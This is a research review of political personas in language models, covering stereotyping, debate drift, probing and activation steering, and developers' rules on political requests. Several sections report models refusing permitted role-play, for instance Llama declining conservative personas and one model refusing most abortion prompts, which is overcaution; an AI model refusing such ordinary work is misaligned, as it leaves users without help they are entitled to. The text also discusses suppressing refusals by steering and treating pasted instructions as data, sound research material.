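A model can stay in character throughout and still reduce the persona to a stereotype. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested this with "incongruous" personas, whose traits rarely occur together in human survey data, such as a liberal who wants more military spending. Models were 9.7% less steerable towards these personas than towards expected combinations, and sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion instead of the one the prompt specified. Models trained on human feedback were easier to steer but expressed a narrower range of views for each persona. A model's multiple-choice answers did not predict how well it could be steered in writing.

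That study used open text and human data on which views go together, so it supports part of what Bućan and colleagues found later with 8values. Questionnaire scoring can't be the only reason models struggle with left-wing traditionalists and similar combinations.

Stereotypes can extend beyond politics. Reusens and colleagues found that in texts from Qwen 2.5 32B, economically right-wing and socially authoritarian personas seemed less agreeable than their left-wing and libertarian counterparts, although the prompt hadn't asked for unpleasant characters. Without a matching human sample, the study can't show how far this departs from real people, but a reader of such texts would encounter right-wing views mostly from less likeable speakers.

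Assigned ideologies also make answers more emphatic. The table shows the share of PCT items on which a model's most likely answer was one of the two "strongly" options, using figures from Debevc and colleagues.

| Persona | Gemma 3 27B: economic | Gemma 3 27B: social | Qwen 3 32B: economic | Qwen 3 32B: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| Libertarian left | 82% | 85% | 83% | 84% |
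| Libertarian right | 86% | 79% | 83% | 80% |
| Authoritarian left | 94% | 87% | 88% | 82% |
| Authoritarian right | 87% | 89% | 84% | 83% |

All four ideologies raised the share by 14 to 33 points. When prompted to answer as an authoritarian leftist, Gemma took a strong position on almost every economic question on the test. Some human ideologues may answer this way, but most groups of voters include many people who lean one way without much conviction.

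Researchers need survey data to tell whether simulated people are too extreme or too alike. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, using personas defined by race and gender, not politics. They gave five open models 100 questions from Pew surveys and measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from that of the corresponding group of Americans, using the Wasserstein distance.

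Two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, gave answers that were further from those of the real groups than random answers would have been. Llama was good at identifying each group's majority opinion, but it did worse than random because in 88% of cases it put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option.

A model can correctly pick a group's most common answer and still do worse than chance overall. Suppose half of a group picks the first of three ordered options, 30% the second and 20% the third. A model that always picks the first is on average $0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.7$ steps from the group. A model that spreads its answers evenly across the three options is 0.3 steps away, although it uses no information about the group.

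Near-certainty is a fault when the prompt names only a group. "You are a conservative" describes tens of millions of Americans, and a model that gives the same answer for all of them leaves out their disagreements. Near-certainty would be fine in a simulated individual, since a particular person usually has a particular opinion.

The form of the prompt affected how stereotyped the texts were. Lutz and colleagues compared direct instructions ("You are a Hispanic woman"), third-person ones ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and a mock interview in which the person states their own background. They also compared explicit labels with names such as "Ms. Hernandez". Names and interviews led to fewer words that set a group apart from white or male personas, such as "heritage" and "resilience". In the most extreme case, OLMo 2 32B was told in English to think of a Hispanic person and write a self-description,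 and it wrote 98.8% of the texts in another language. When a surname replaced the label, it wrote all of them in English.

Less stereotyped writing did not always mean more accurate opinions. In OLMo 2 7B, the model closest to the survey data, the interview format reduced the distance from about 0.14 to 0.12 when it contained an explicit label, but names brought no improvement. Lutz and colleagues expect their findings on format to apply to political leaning as well. That is plausible and would be easy to test, because a mock interview about how someone votes and why is no harder to write than "You are a conservative".

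Political personas can also vary too much. *Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) had open models answer a moral foundations questionnaire repeatedly in political roles and compared the results with human answers. The same model in the same role gave inconsistent results from one repetition to the next. This is compatible with the finding that models are too uniform. Real conservatives differ from each other in stable ways, so someone who values obedience on one question tends to value it on the next. Rerunning a prompt a thousand times produces varied answers, but not the stable differences found among a thousand people. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, earlier research had found too little variance together with weaker relationships between answers than people show.

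### Debates that slide back to the default

In a simulated debate, each framed model has to hold its position against an opponent. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) assigned agents political perspectives and had them debate contested American issues. The agents tended to move towards the model's default lean despite their instructions, and the debates did not develop as research on human discussion predicts.

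They then changed the model's default political lean by training it further on text it had generated itself, and the debating agents shifted toward the new lean. If the agents had only been yielding to better arguments or compromising, changing the underlying model should not have changed where they ended up. The models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and newer ones may stay in an assigned role longer.

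Other work covers only parts of the question. The chat test by Reusens and colleagues added only one follow-up, after which the persona was slightly clearer. *PoliticsBench* tracked only default positions, so it could not show whether a prompted position reverts to the default. Lu and colleagues observed drift away from the Assistant character, so a long conversation does not by itself return a model to it.

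One proposed cause is that the persona prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model reads. A 200-word prompt is most of that text before the first reply, but only about 6% after twenty turns of 150 words each, and the rest may draw the model away from the persona. However, half of those turns are the agent's own speeches. If they were in character, they are further evidence of who is speaking and should strengthen the role. The persona is at risk once the agent concedes a point, because the model then continues the speech of someone who concedes things.

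Debating agents may also conform to their opponents. An opponent's message resembles one from a user with strong opinions, and the user cues that Fu and colleagues tested shifted models' answers even when the models had an assigned role. Two agents built on a model like Kimi K2.5, which moved away from users' opinions, might move further apart as they debate.

The default, the receding instruction and conformity predict different things, and experiments could separate them:

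- If a left-leaning model plays a moderate libertarian against someone well to its right, the pull of the default should move it left, while conformity should move it right.
- Repeating the persona before every turn should stop the movement if the cause is a receding instruction.
- Replacing the opponent's speeches with equally long text about gardening would leave the instruction just as distant but give the agent nobody to agree with.

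Measuring drift turn by turn also needs a reference. Let $Y_t$ be the position of the framed agent after $t$ turns and $B_t$ the position of an unframed one after reading the same opposing speeches. The share of the original displacement that survives is

$$R_t = \frac{Y_t - B_t}{Y_0 - B_0}.$$

Suppose a model's baseline is −3 on a left-right scale from −10 to +10, and a libertarian persona starts at +6, a shift of 9 points. After ten turns of debate, the libertarian is at +1.5. If the unframed agent is still at −3, the gap between them is 4.5 points, so half of the original shift remains. If the debate has moved the unframed agent to −1, the gap is 2.5 points and only 28% of the shift remains, because the other 2 points of the libertarian's distance from −3 come from the debate. Researchers should take each reading on a copy of the conversation, because otherwise the question becomes part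 of the transcript and may reinforce the persona.

### A Marxist who recommends market incentives

Even a good measure of a model's political position can't show whether the character it is playing would have changed its mind the same way. In a hypothetical case, a prompt tells a model to act as a Marxist adviser to a city that is short of flats. The model first blames the shortage on building for profit and proposes that the city build on public land. The user objects that this will take fifteen years and asks what to do now. The model, still calling itself a Marxist, recommends tax relief for private developers.

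A judge that compares this recommendation with a list of typical Marxist policies would record drift, even though Marxists have made similar recommendations. Lenin's New Economic Policy brought back private trade in 1921, and market socialists want worker-owned firms to compete with each other. Whether the reply has drifted therefore depends on its reasons. Suppose it continues in one of two ways.

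In the first ending, the model writes that competition gets homes built at the lowest cost and that the city should rely on it. In the second, it writes that the city has no building firm of its own and must pay private ones until it does. It adds that the land should stay public and that the relief should end when the city's own firm is ready, because the relief gives public money to the owners of capital.

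*Personascope*, a method for measuring how deeply models adopt personas, suggests how to score this. It puts 30 prompts to each combination of model, persona and way of inducing the persona, and a judge model grades every response against a written rubric. Questions about identity count towards one score and behaviour towards another, so a model that only claims to be the character can't do well on both. A rubric for the Marxist adviser could award 0 to 2 points on each of five items:

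| Item | Competition ending | Stopgap ending |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks as a Marxist | 2 | 2 |
| Argues from ownership and class | 0 | 2 |
| Ties the incentive to a constraint Marxists would recognise | 0 | 2 |
| Treats private profit as a cost | 0 | 2 |
| Recommends a typically Marxist policy | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 8 |

Both endings would pass if judged only on the first item and fail if judged only on the last. Only the middle three items distinguish a Marxist who compromises from an assistant that still uses the Marxist's name but has dropped the Marxist premises.

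The stopgap ending could still be the model's default advice with Marxist reasons attached. A follow-up could test this by telling the model that the city's firm can now build everything the city needs. A model reasoning from the Marxist argument should then withdraw the tax relief, while the default assistant would more likely keep a policy that seems to work. Running the exchange many times would also help. Marxists disagree about such compromises, so if every run ends with tax relief, with or without the persona, drift becomes the better explanation.

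The judge also needs testing. If it is a language model, it may share the stereotypes of the model it grades, and would then score an unorthodox Marxist lower than one who recites slogans. Developers who tuned a persona to score well with such a judge would get a more consistent but less accurate portrayal of a Marxist. Before relying on the judge's scores, researchers could give it real essays by Marxists who disagree about markets and check that it classifies both sides as Marxist.

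## Studies of political representations inside the model

The reasons a model gives in a written argument may not match the computation that produced its conclusion. Researchers who can download the model can examine part of that computation. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to choose the next token. A persona prompt can change a model's politics only by changing these activations.

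### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a known quantity, such as a politician's ideology, from a model's activations. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, built probes for Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B in four steps:

1. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 politicians (the president and everyone who served in the US Congress of 2019–2021), and started the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that".
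2. They recorded the activations of every attention head at the end of this text. An attention head is a small unit that gathers information from earlier tokens. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them, and each produces 128 numbers.
3. They looked up each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. It runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).
4. For each head, they fitted weights that predicted the scores of half the politicians, and tested them on the other half.

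The prediction is a weighted sum of the head's activations $x_i$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i \theta_i x_i$$

If a head produced only two numbers and the fitted weights $\theta_i$ were 0.5 and −0.2, activations of 1 and 2 would give a predicted score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1, slightly right of centre. The weights also define a direction, so adding a positive multiple of (0.5, −0.2) to the activations raises the predicted score and subtracting one lowers it.

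A probe with 128 weights, fitted to only 276 politicians, could easily pick up chance patterns. Kim and colleagues therefore penalised large weights and, as a check, fitted probes to randomly shuffled scores. The best heads reached a rank correlation of only about 0.15 with the shuffled scores, compared with about 0.85 for the real ones. More flexible formulas did hardly any better, so a linear one seems to capture most of the information about ideology in the activations.

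Much of that accuracy could come from party membership alone. Imagine a probe that identifies every politician's party but orders the members of each party at random. If the parties are equally large and every Democrat scores to the left of every Republican, its overall rank correlation is still 0.75. If the probe also achieves a correlation of $r$ within each party, the overall figure is

$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,r.$$

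Under these assumptions, a $\rho$ of 0.85 implies an $r$ of 0.4. The probes would then capture some of the differences between, say, a moderate and a left-wing Democrat, but much less precisely than 0.85 suggests.

When the 32 best probes were applied unchanged to prompts about 400 American news outlets, their averaged predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant. This makes it unlikely that the probes had only memorised facts about politicians.

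### Pushing a model left or right

To find out whether the direction affects what a model writes, Kim and colleagues added it to the activations at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the head's activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Positive values push right. This method is called activation steering. The models wrote 1,134 short texts on nine issues, such as immigration and gun control, and GPT-4o rated their slant. Its ratings closely matched those of a politically balanced group of ten people on a sample of 21 texts.

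All three models moved in the intended direction. The correlation between $\alpha$ and the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama and about 0.4 for the other two. But the steered texts did not always express a consistent view. When steered to the right, Llama wrote that people should be able to marry anyone they choose regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. When $\alpha$ went beyond 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of texts were coherent.

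A probe's accuracy also does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. One head in layer 26 of Llama predicted the politicians' scores almost as well as the best head (0.84 against 0.85). Yet changing heads from layer 22 onwards did not measurably affect the slant of the text, while changing earlier heads did.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probe would score a random Republican tweet further right than a random Democratic tweet about 94% of the time. When asked directly, the model named the correct party for only 64% of tweets. The two figures measure different things, but Tam argues that the model encodes more about party than it reports.

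Tam then steered the model on 150 unfinished sentences. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of fairer health care when steered left and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. The rightward completion, produced at the weakest steering strength tested, included an invented quotation from a real Republican congressman. Steering failed in some published examples. Both directions produced opposition to repealing Obamacare. On enlarging the Supreme Court, steering left produced a made-up warning from Barack Obama, while steering right produced an argument that enlargement would be constitutional.

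Removing the partisan direction didn't reliably make the text neutral either. The model still completed the Medicare sentence with "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that partisanship may be encoded in several directions, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed.

### Where a left-right direction stops working

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) tested whether the direction that predicts DW-NOMINATE scores also affects other tasks. It carried over well to detecting political bias in text, but less well to simulating how people vote, and pushing the model towards liberal positions had a different-sized effect from pushing it towards conservative ones. Zhang concludes that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures. In a longer thesis of the same title, Zhang (2026) extends the work to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1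 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and attributes the uneven voting results to post-training. Comparing models before and after post-training would test that explanation more directly.

A prompt could therefore change how partisan a model sounds, or how it judges other people's bias, without changing its simulated decisions as much.

The American direction also transfers unevenly between countries. When Kim and colleagues applied their Llama probes to 411 political parties outside the United States, the correlation with the parties' left-right scores was 0.53 overall, but it was above 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia and negative in some other countries. Steering can also work in languages other than English. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the PCT in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of each statement. They report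 that changing the activations reliably moved the models' positions in multiple languages.

A single left-right axis can also merge distinct political ideas. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, fitted separate directions for economics, diplomacy, civil liberty and society in eight open models. They report that the directions for economic equality and state authority had a correlation of 0.85 in an early layer of Llama 3 8B, but −0.17 by layer 28.

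These figures do not explain why the models that Debevc and colleagues tested were poor at playing authoritarian leftists. If the directions for equality and authority pointed the same way, the role should be easy, and if they were nearly unrelated, it should be no harder than other roles. The difficulty may come from how the directions relate to the answers, or from the questionnaire. Debevc and colleagues also tested different models from the ones these figures describe.

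### What a persona prompt changes inside

Probing and steering show that models contain political directions, but they don't show that persona prompts work through those directions. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) came closer to showing this by recording activations under two one-line system prompts, "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They tested eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B.

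The researchers built 33 axes of meaning, such as good–bad and soft–hard. Each axis is the average difference between the activations for ten pairs of opposite words. They measured where about 9,500 common words fell on these axes. Without a system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis had almost no correlation with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal prompt (0.75), as were words nearer "conservative" under the conservative prompt (0.79).

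The two personas changed the relations between axes in similar ways across the eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84. The changes also resembled the differences between simple word models trained separately on liberal and conservative texts (0.64). A short prompt therefore seems to bring out associations typical of each side's writing.

Adding a vector to the activations can't produce this change directly. If $h(a)$ and $h(b)$ are the activations for two opposite words and steering adds the same vector $v$ to both, then

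$$\big(h(a) + v\big) - \big(h(b) + v\big) = h(a) - h(b).$$

A constant push moves every word together at the layer where the researcher intervenes, so the difference that defines the axis stays exactly the same, whereas a persona prompt rearranges the words. Later layers may still respond differently to the push, because they don't treat all activations alike. The same push can also have different side effects under different prompts. Kozlowski and colleagues steered along one axis while the model rated words on another, and the differences between the personas' axes predicted the differences in side effects (0.69).

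The prompts also affected an internal measure of truth. The researchers trained a probe on uncontroversial true and false statements, then applied it to disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse. The probe's median probability that these claims were true was 86% without a system prompt, 98% under the liberal prompt and well below 50% under the conservative one. Its readings for ordinary facts hardly changed. Because the probe measures the model's internal state rather than its answers, these results don't show that the model would state different facts to a user.

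Few studies compare prompting and steering on the same model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) did so for non-political traits and instructions. The best steering methods beat prompting on most models, but not consistently, and adjusting the steering strength for each activation worked better than keeping it constant. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) is closer to politics, pairing persona prompts with steering vectors on the same moral themes, such as loyalty versus betrayal. Each vector comes from only one pair of contrasting prompts, so a weak result might reflect how those prompts were worded.

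Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested prompting and steering on political statements with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma could take either side when prompted, and steering moved it smoothly towards conservative answers. Llama often gave no answer when told to be conservative, and steering it in that direction mostly produced more non-answers. Gemma was therefore easier to move with both methods, though this does not show that the methods work in the same way.

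Internal measurements could also help explain saturation, such as the weaker economic shift that Bućan and colleagues found under their most radical left-wing persona. Many networks rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. If the original activations have length 1 and a push of size $\alpha$ points in an unrelated direction, the push makes up

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}}$$

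of the rescaled result. This is 0.71 for a push of 1, 0.89 for a push of 2 and 0.97 for a push of 4, so each doubling adds less. If stronger prompts act like larger pushes, rescaling could explain why scores level off, but not why they fall.

Measuring how strongly mild, medium and radical personas activate a political direction would show where the limit arises. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) describes a suitable method, which records how strongly about 280,000 persona prompts activate directions associated with political parties. If the activation kept rising while the questionnaire score levelled off, the limit would lie in later layers or in the questionnaire. If both levelled off, the model's response to the prompt would itself have reached a limit.

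### Can a refusal reflect a missing concept?

Kabir and colleagues propose that Llama failed to answer as a conservative because it lacked the necessary political concepts, not because a safety rule stopped it. In their terms, a model has ideological depth if it can follow political instructions without failing and has a rich set of political features in its activations.

The study counted features using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature matches one recognisable concept. Across 126 political statements, 18,458 features were active in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. The average number of active features per statement was 7.3 times as high in Gemma as in Llama.

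The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to identify each statement's topic from descriptions of the active features. It could not do so in 69% of cases for Llama and 39% for Gemma. Finally, they switched off 71 of Gemma's most relevant features. Gemma had almost never refused before, but it then refused more often on most topics.

The last experiment is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because Kabir and colleagues changed the features and observed the result. But any damage might make a model default to refusing. They compared the altered model with the intact one, and acknowledge that some failures may come from a general loss of ability. Switching off 71 unrelated features of similar strength would show whether the features' political content mattered.

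The feature counts are weaker evidence because they include every feature that was active while the model read a political statement, even features unrelated to politics, and because they depend on how each autoencoder was trained. The Llama autoencoder was trained on the base model, before post-training, but the researchers applied it to the chat version, citing earlier work suggesting that this is acceptable.

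Other findings strongly suggest that Llama 3.1 8B does have conservative concepts. Tam found a clear partisan direction in this model, and Kozlowski and colleagues found that a conservative prompt reorganised its associations much as conservative texts would. The model also moved well to the right when Bernardelle and colleagues gave it a right-authoritarian label and no way to refuse. A version altered to refuse less also moved well to the right when given D'Avenia and Basile's paragraph about Donald Trump.

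These results suggest that Llama has conservative positions available and that something else often stops it from expressing them. They don't prove that it can argue well as a conservative, since choosing an option or taking a side is easier than building a case. A direct test would be to suppress Llama's refusals and repeat the persona prompts. Fluent conservative arguments would point to a learned habit of refusing, while confused or liberal ones would support the missing-concept explanation.

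The hypothesis has even less support for large commercial models. Kabir and colleagues leave open whether their results hold at larger scales, and outside researchers cannot read these models' activations. The behavioural evidence counts against it, because all seven commercial models in the study by Bućan and colleagues moved, on average, in the requested direction under every persona. When such a model refuses to play a conservative or a Marxist, the cause is more likely to be a rule or a trained habit than a missing concept. A missing concept is more plausible for obscure traditions.

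Researchers can check whether a model has a political tradition's concepts without access to its activations by asking it to explain how a follower would argue, rather than to play one. If the model explains the position accurately but refuses to speak as its advocate, it has the concepts. A poor explanation is harder to interpret, because the rule that causes the refusal might also limit what the model will explain.

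## Refusals, neutral answers and the developers' rules

When a commercial model declines to argue as a nationalist, or gives a balanced overview instead, it may be doing what its developer intended. The large developers publish rules for political requests that mostly allow role-play and one-sided argument, but are stricter about slanted answers nobody requested and about hatred, violence and campaigning.

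### What OpenAI allows on request

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), objectivity remains the default, but users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The model should not infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear.

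A model should carry out an explicit request such as "Argue as a libertarian that the state should not cap rents", but a user who has only mentioned being a libertarian has not asked for a libertarian answer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an OpenAI example in which a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies. In the good answer, the model explains the decision and gives the views of supporters and critics, while in the bad one it tells the user that the court's conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that the model may take the Democratic side if the user explicitly asks for a partisan view.

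Törnberg and Schimmel found that models moved right when a user mentioned being a conservative Republican, which is the kind of shift this rule is meant to prevent. They ran their tests six months before the revision. OpenAI acknowledges that its models still do not fully follow the document, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports.

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, context alone can override a default that is a "guideline". For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default, and the objectivity rule, as Infobae describes it, works this way. Quoted text has no authority, so if a user pastes in a party leaflet that ends "answer as a patriot", the model should treat those words as material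 to discuss.

According to thezvi, this ranking of instructions is basically the same in the 2026 version, but many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. A harder case than the committed Democrat would be a user who asked for libertarian commentary on taxes last month and now asks about rent caps. Infobae describes an example about job offers that may help. In that example, the model can use priorities the person mentioned earlier if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. By analogy, it could give a libertarian analysis of rent caps, explain why it chose that angle and offer a general one.

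OpenAI also discourages refusals. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, the company wrote that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes this line from the same version: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". A model that refuses to make the libertarian case against rent caps would not meet that standard.

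A neutral answer still involves political choices. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is going to be less constrained on sensitive topics* discusses an example from the February 2025 document in which a user asks "Don't all lives matter?" The model agrees that they do, then adds that people who reject the premise of "Black lives matter" have used the phrase "all lives matter." TechRadar argues that the choice of context is an editorial decision, and expects both sides to dislike this choice.

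### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for a position it does not hold, in terms that people who hold it would recognise. Operators can turn off the default balance, for instance in an app for debating practice. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only sincere claims, so writing a persuasive essay or playing a role does not count as lying.

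Under Google's similar guidance, its Gemini app should present several viewpoints on divisive topics unless the user asks for a particular one. Google's separate policy on prohibited uses bans hate speech, incitement to violence and deceptive claims about democratic processes, with exceptions for educational and artistic work.

xAI has taken a different approach to partisan requests. A system prompt for Grok that the company published in July 2025 covered subjective political questions that force a certain format or a partisan reply. Grok was free to ignore such restrictions and give a non-partisan view. Read literally, this would let it set aside a forced-choice questionnaire. Bućan and colleagues found that Grok 4.3 followed their personas, but they reached the model through a developer interface and supplied their own system prompt. Their result therefore may not carry over to the Grok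 app.

### From an essay to a campaign

A user can ask for one essay in favour of gun control, but ten thousand versions, each fitted to a particular voter's fears, could fall under OpenAI's ban on using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. OpenAI also bars using them to erode participation in civic processes, and thezvi found both bans unchanged in 2026. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec also included a rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the rules that neither developers nor users could override.

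Messages designed to keep people from voting would clearly break the rule on civic participation. Voting advice is a less clear case, because telling a user which party best fits their views neither deceives them nor discourages them from voting.

Some companies' usage policies also restrict campaigning, but they bind customers rather than the model, so a ban doesn't mean that the model will refuse. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced its broader ban on campaign material with a ban on deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, note that OpenAI's policy bans political campaigning outright, but that its automated content filter did not check for it. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 did not mention campaigning.

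### When a role leads to prohibited content

Two of OpenAI's rules matter most for political roles. The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025), a post on a blog run mainly by law professors, quotes both from the February 2025 version of the rules. One forbids content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas that promote violence, but allows critical or factual discussion, for instance in journalism or history. The other forbids slurs, insults and dehumanising language about protected groups, unless the context is critical or educational and the text does not endorse the hatred.

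Suppose a user asks a model to argue, as a nationalist, that a city should reserve its public housing for citizens. The model can do this without insulting anyone, by arguing that a state's first duty is to its own members. If the user then asks it to have the nationalist call a religious minority vermin, the model should decline despite the role, because anyone could copy the passage out of the conversation and use it as abuse. It can still continue the housing argument in character.

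The rule is harder to apply if the user asks the nationalist to argue that immigrants should not get housing because they do not share the nation's values. The argument contains no slur, but it attributes a fault to a whole group. The rule as quoted lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, followed by "etc.", so it is unclear whether it covers immigrants. Two models trained on this text could reasonably respond differently.

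The main risk of assigning a model a revolutionary role is incitement. A model playing a Marxist can argue that private ownership of housing is unjust, that parliaments will never abolish it and that workers should take power through a general strike. But it should not write a leaflet urging readers to attack landlords.

A history teacher might ask for something in between, such as a speech by a Bolshevik in 1917 defending the armed seizure of power. The speech would praise political violence, which the rule forbids, and it would not be critical or factual discussion. But its purpose would be educational, and education is one of the contexts listed in the rule. A model could arguably follow the rule either by refusing or by writing the speech as a historical document.

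These cases also affect how researchers should count refusals. A model that rejects the word "vermin" but argues for citizens-only housing has accepted the role and declined one sentence. Recording this as a refusal will make the model look unwilling to represent nationalists at all.

### The US order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the end user has prompted those judgements or can readily see them.

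The order therefore allows models to take political roles. An official who asks for a libertarian critique of a draft regulation has prompted the viewpoint. But if the vendor used a hidden system prompt to tell the model to favour free-market solutions, the official would not have asked for the slant and could not see it. Vendors can comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, so compliance depends partly on whether a slant is visible.

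The order is less clear about user cues. If an official mentions being a conservative and the model's answers move right, the official arguably prompted the shift. The developer may not have intended it either, and the order covers only intentional slant. OpenAI's 2026 rule is stricter here because it requires an explicit request for a perspective. The order applies only to federal purchases, not to the chatbots the public uses.

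### How often models refuse a role or stay neutral

Models rarely refuse in questionnaire experiments that assign a role. In the main experiment by Bućan and colleagues, only 10 of the 63,700 answers were still missing after one retry, and six of those were refusals. The prompt required one of five labels, which could have discouraged refusals, so the researchers ran a small check in which DeepSeek was free to refuse any statement. It refused 5 times in 420 (1.19%).

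Bućan and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that refusals do little to limit steering. But it comes from one model, DeepSeek, under three personas, none economically right-wing. With so few refusals, DeepSeek's true rate under these conditions could plausibly be between 0.5% and 2.8%, and the other six models might refuse more often.

Neutral answers were much more common, but only without a persona. Their share fell from about 38% to 2% under the strongest economic-left persona, and to less than 1% under the strongest authoritarian and libertarian ones. The share without a persona varied widely between models. Qwen was neutral on 81.6% of items and Gemini on 6.4%. Without Qwen, the average would be about 31%.

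A model that answers "neutral" to most items starts near the centre, so taking sides counts as displacement even if its earlier answers didn't favour the other side. Part of Qwen's large average shift may therefore come from fewer neutral answers under a persona.

Wachter and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and the very small Llama 3.2 1B to say in open text how far they agreed with 105 political statements. Another model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement and a fifth category for replies that avoided a clear stance. The table shows the share of replies in the fifth category for each model and for versions that the researchers had made left-wing or right-wing.

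| Version | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.6% | 55.0% |
| Left-wing | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Right-wing | 1.7% | 12.6% |

The left- and right-wing versions had extra training on political text as well as an ideological system prompt, so the drop can't be attributed to the prompt alone. The fifth category also mixes refusals with balanced replies. Röttger and colleagues found very few outright refusals among the unusable replies they read, so the 92.6% should not be taken as a refusal rate.

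Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are far less biased than earlier studies claimed. Their data better support the narrower claim that these two models usually avoided taking a side. When the off-the-shelf models did take a side, their scores fell between those of the versions deliberately slanted left and right, but a model can score in that range and still lean noticeably.

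### Why refusals were more common in POLI-SHIFT

Some models refused far more often in POLI-SHIFT, where the prompt described the user and gave the model no role. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues report these refusal rates on the first attempt, before they retried the refused prompts:

| Model | All users | Conservative | Liberal | Neutral label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 34.6% | 21.2% | 33.3% |
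| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 25.5% | 16.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 7.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 5.4% of prompts and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. Apart from the Llama models, all the open-weight models refused less than 1%.

Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the prompts about abortion, but only 4.5% of those about Gaza and 2.5% of those about Ukraine. A liberal label raised its overall refusal rate by about 4 percentage points compared with a neutral label, and a conservative label raised it by about 14.

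Gemini seldom refused outright, but it gave a usable rating for only 59% of biography prompts, even after retries. Most of its other replies were overviews of the issue that never stated a rating, and raising the limit on answer length tenfold did not help. Ratings were missing for 47% of conservative profiles and 37% of liberal ones. Without a biography in the prompt, Gemini rated only 48% of the survey questions, so describing the user seems to have made it more likely to give a rating, though less so for conservatives.

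The missing answers leave some doubt about the measured effect of a user's politics. When the researchers compared only questions that Haiku had answered for both liberal and conservative users, the gap between its answers to the two groups shrank from 0.61 to 0.58 points. The same restriction reduced Gemini's gap from 1.06 to 0.90. Depending on what Haiku's missing answers would have been, its gap could have been anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15.

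Retries explain little of the difference from Bućan and colleagues' study. Even after retries, Haiku had no usable answer for 12% of biography prompts, whereas only 64 answers (0.1%) in the persona study's main data needed a retry.

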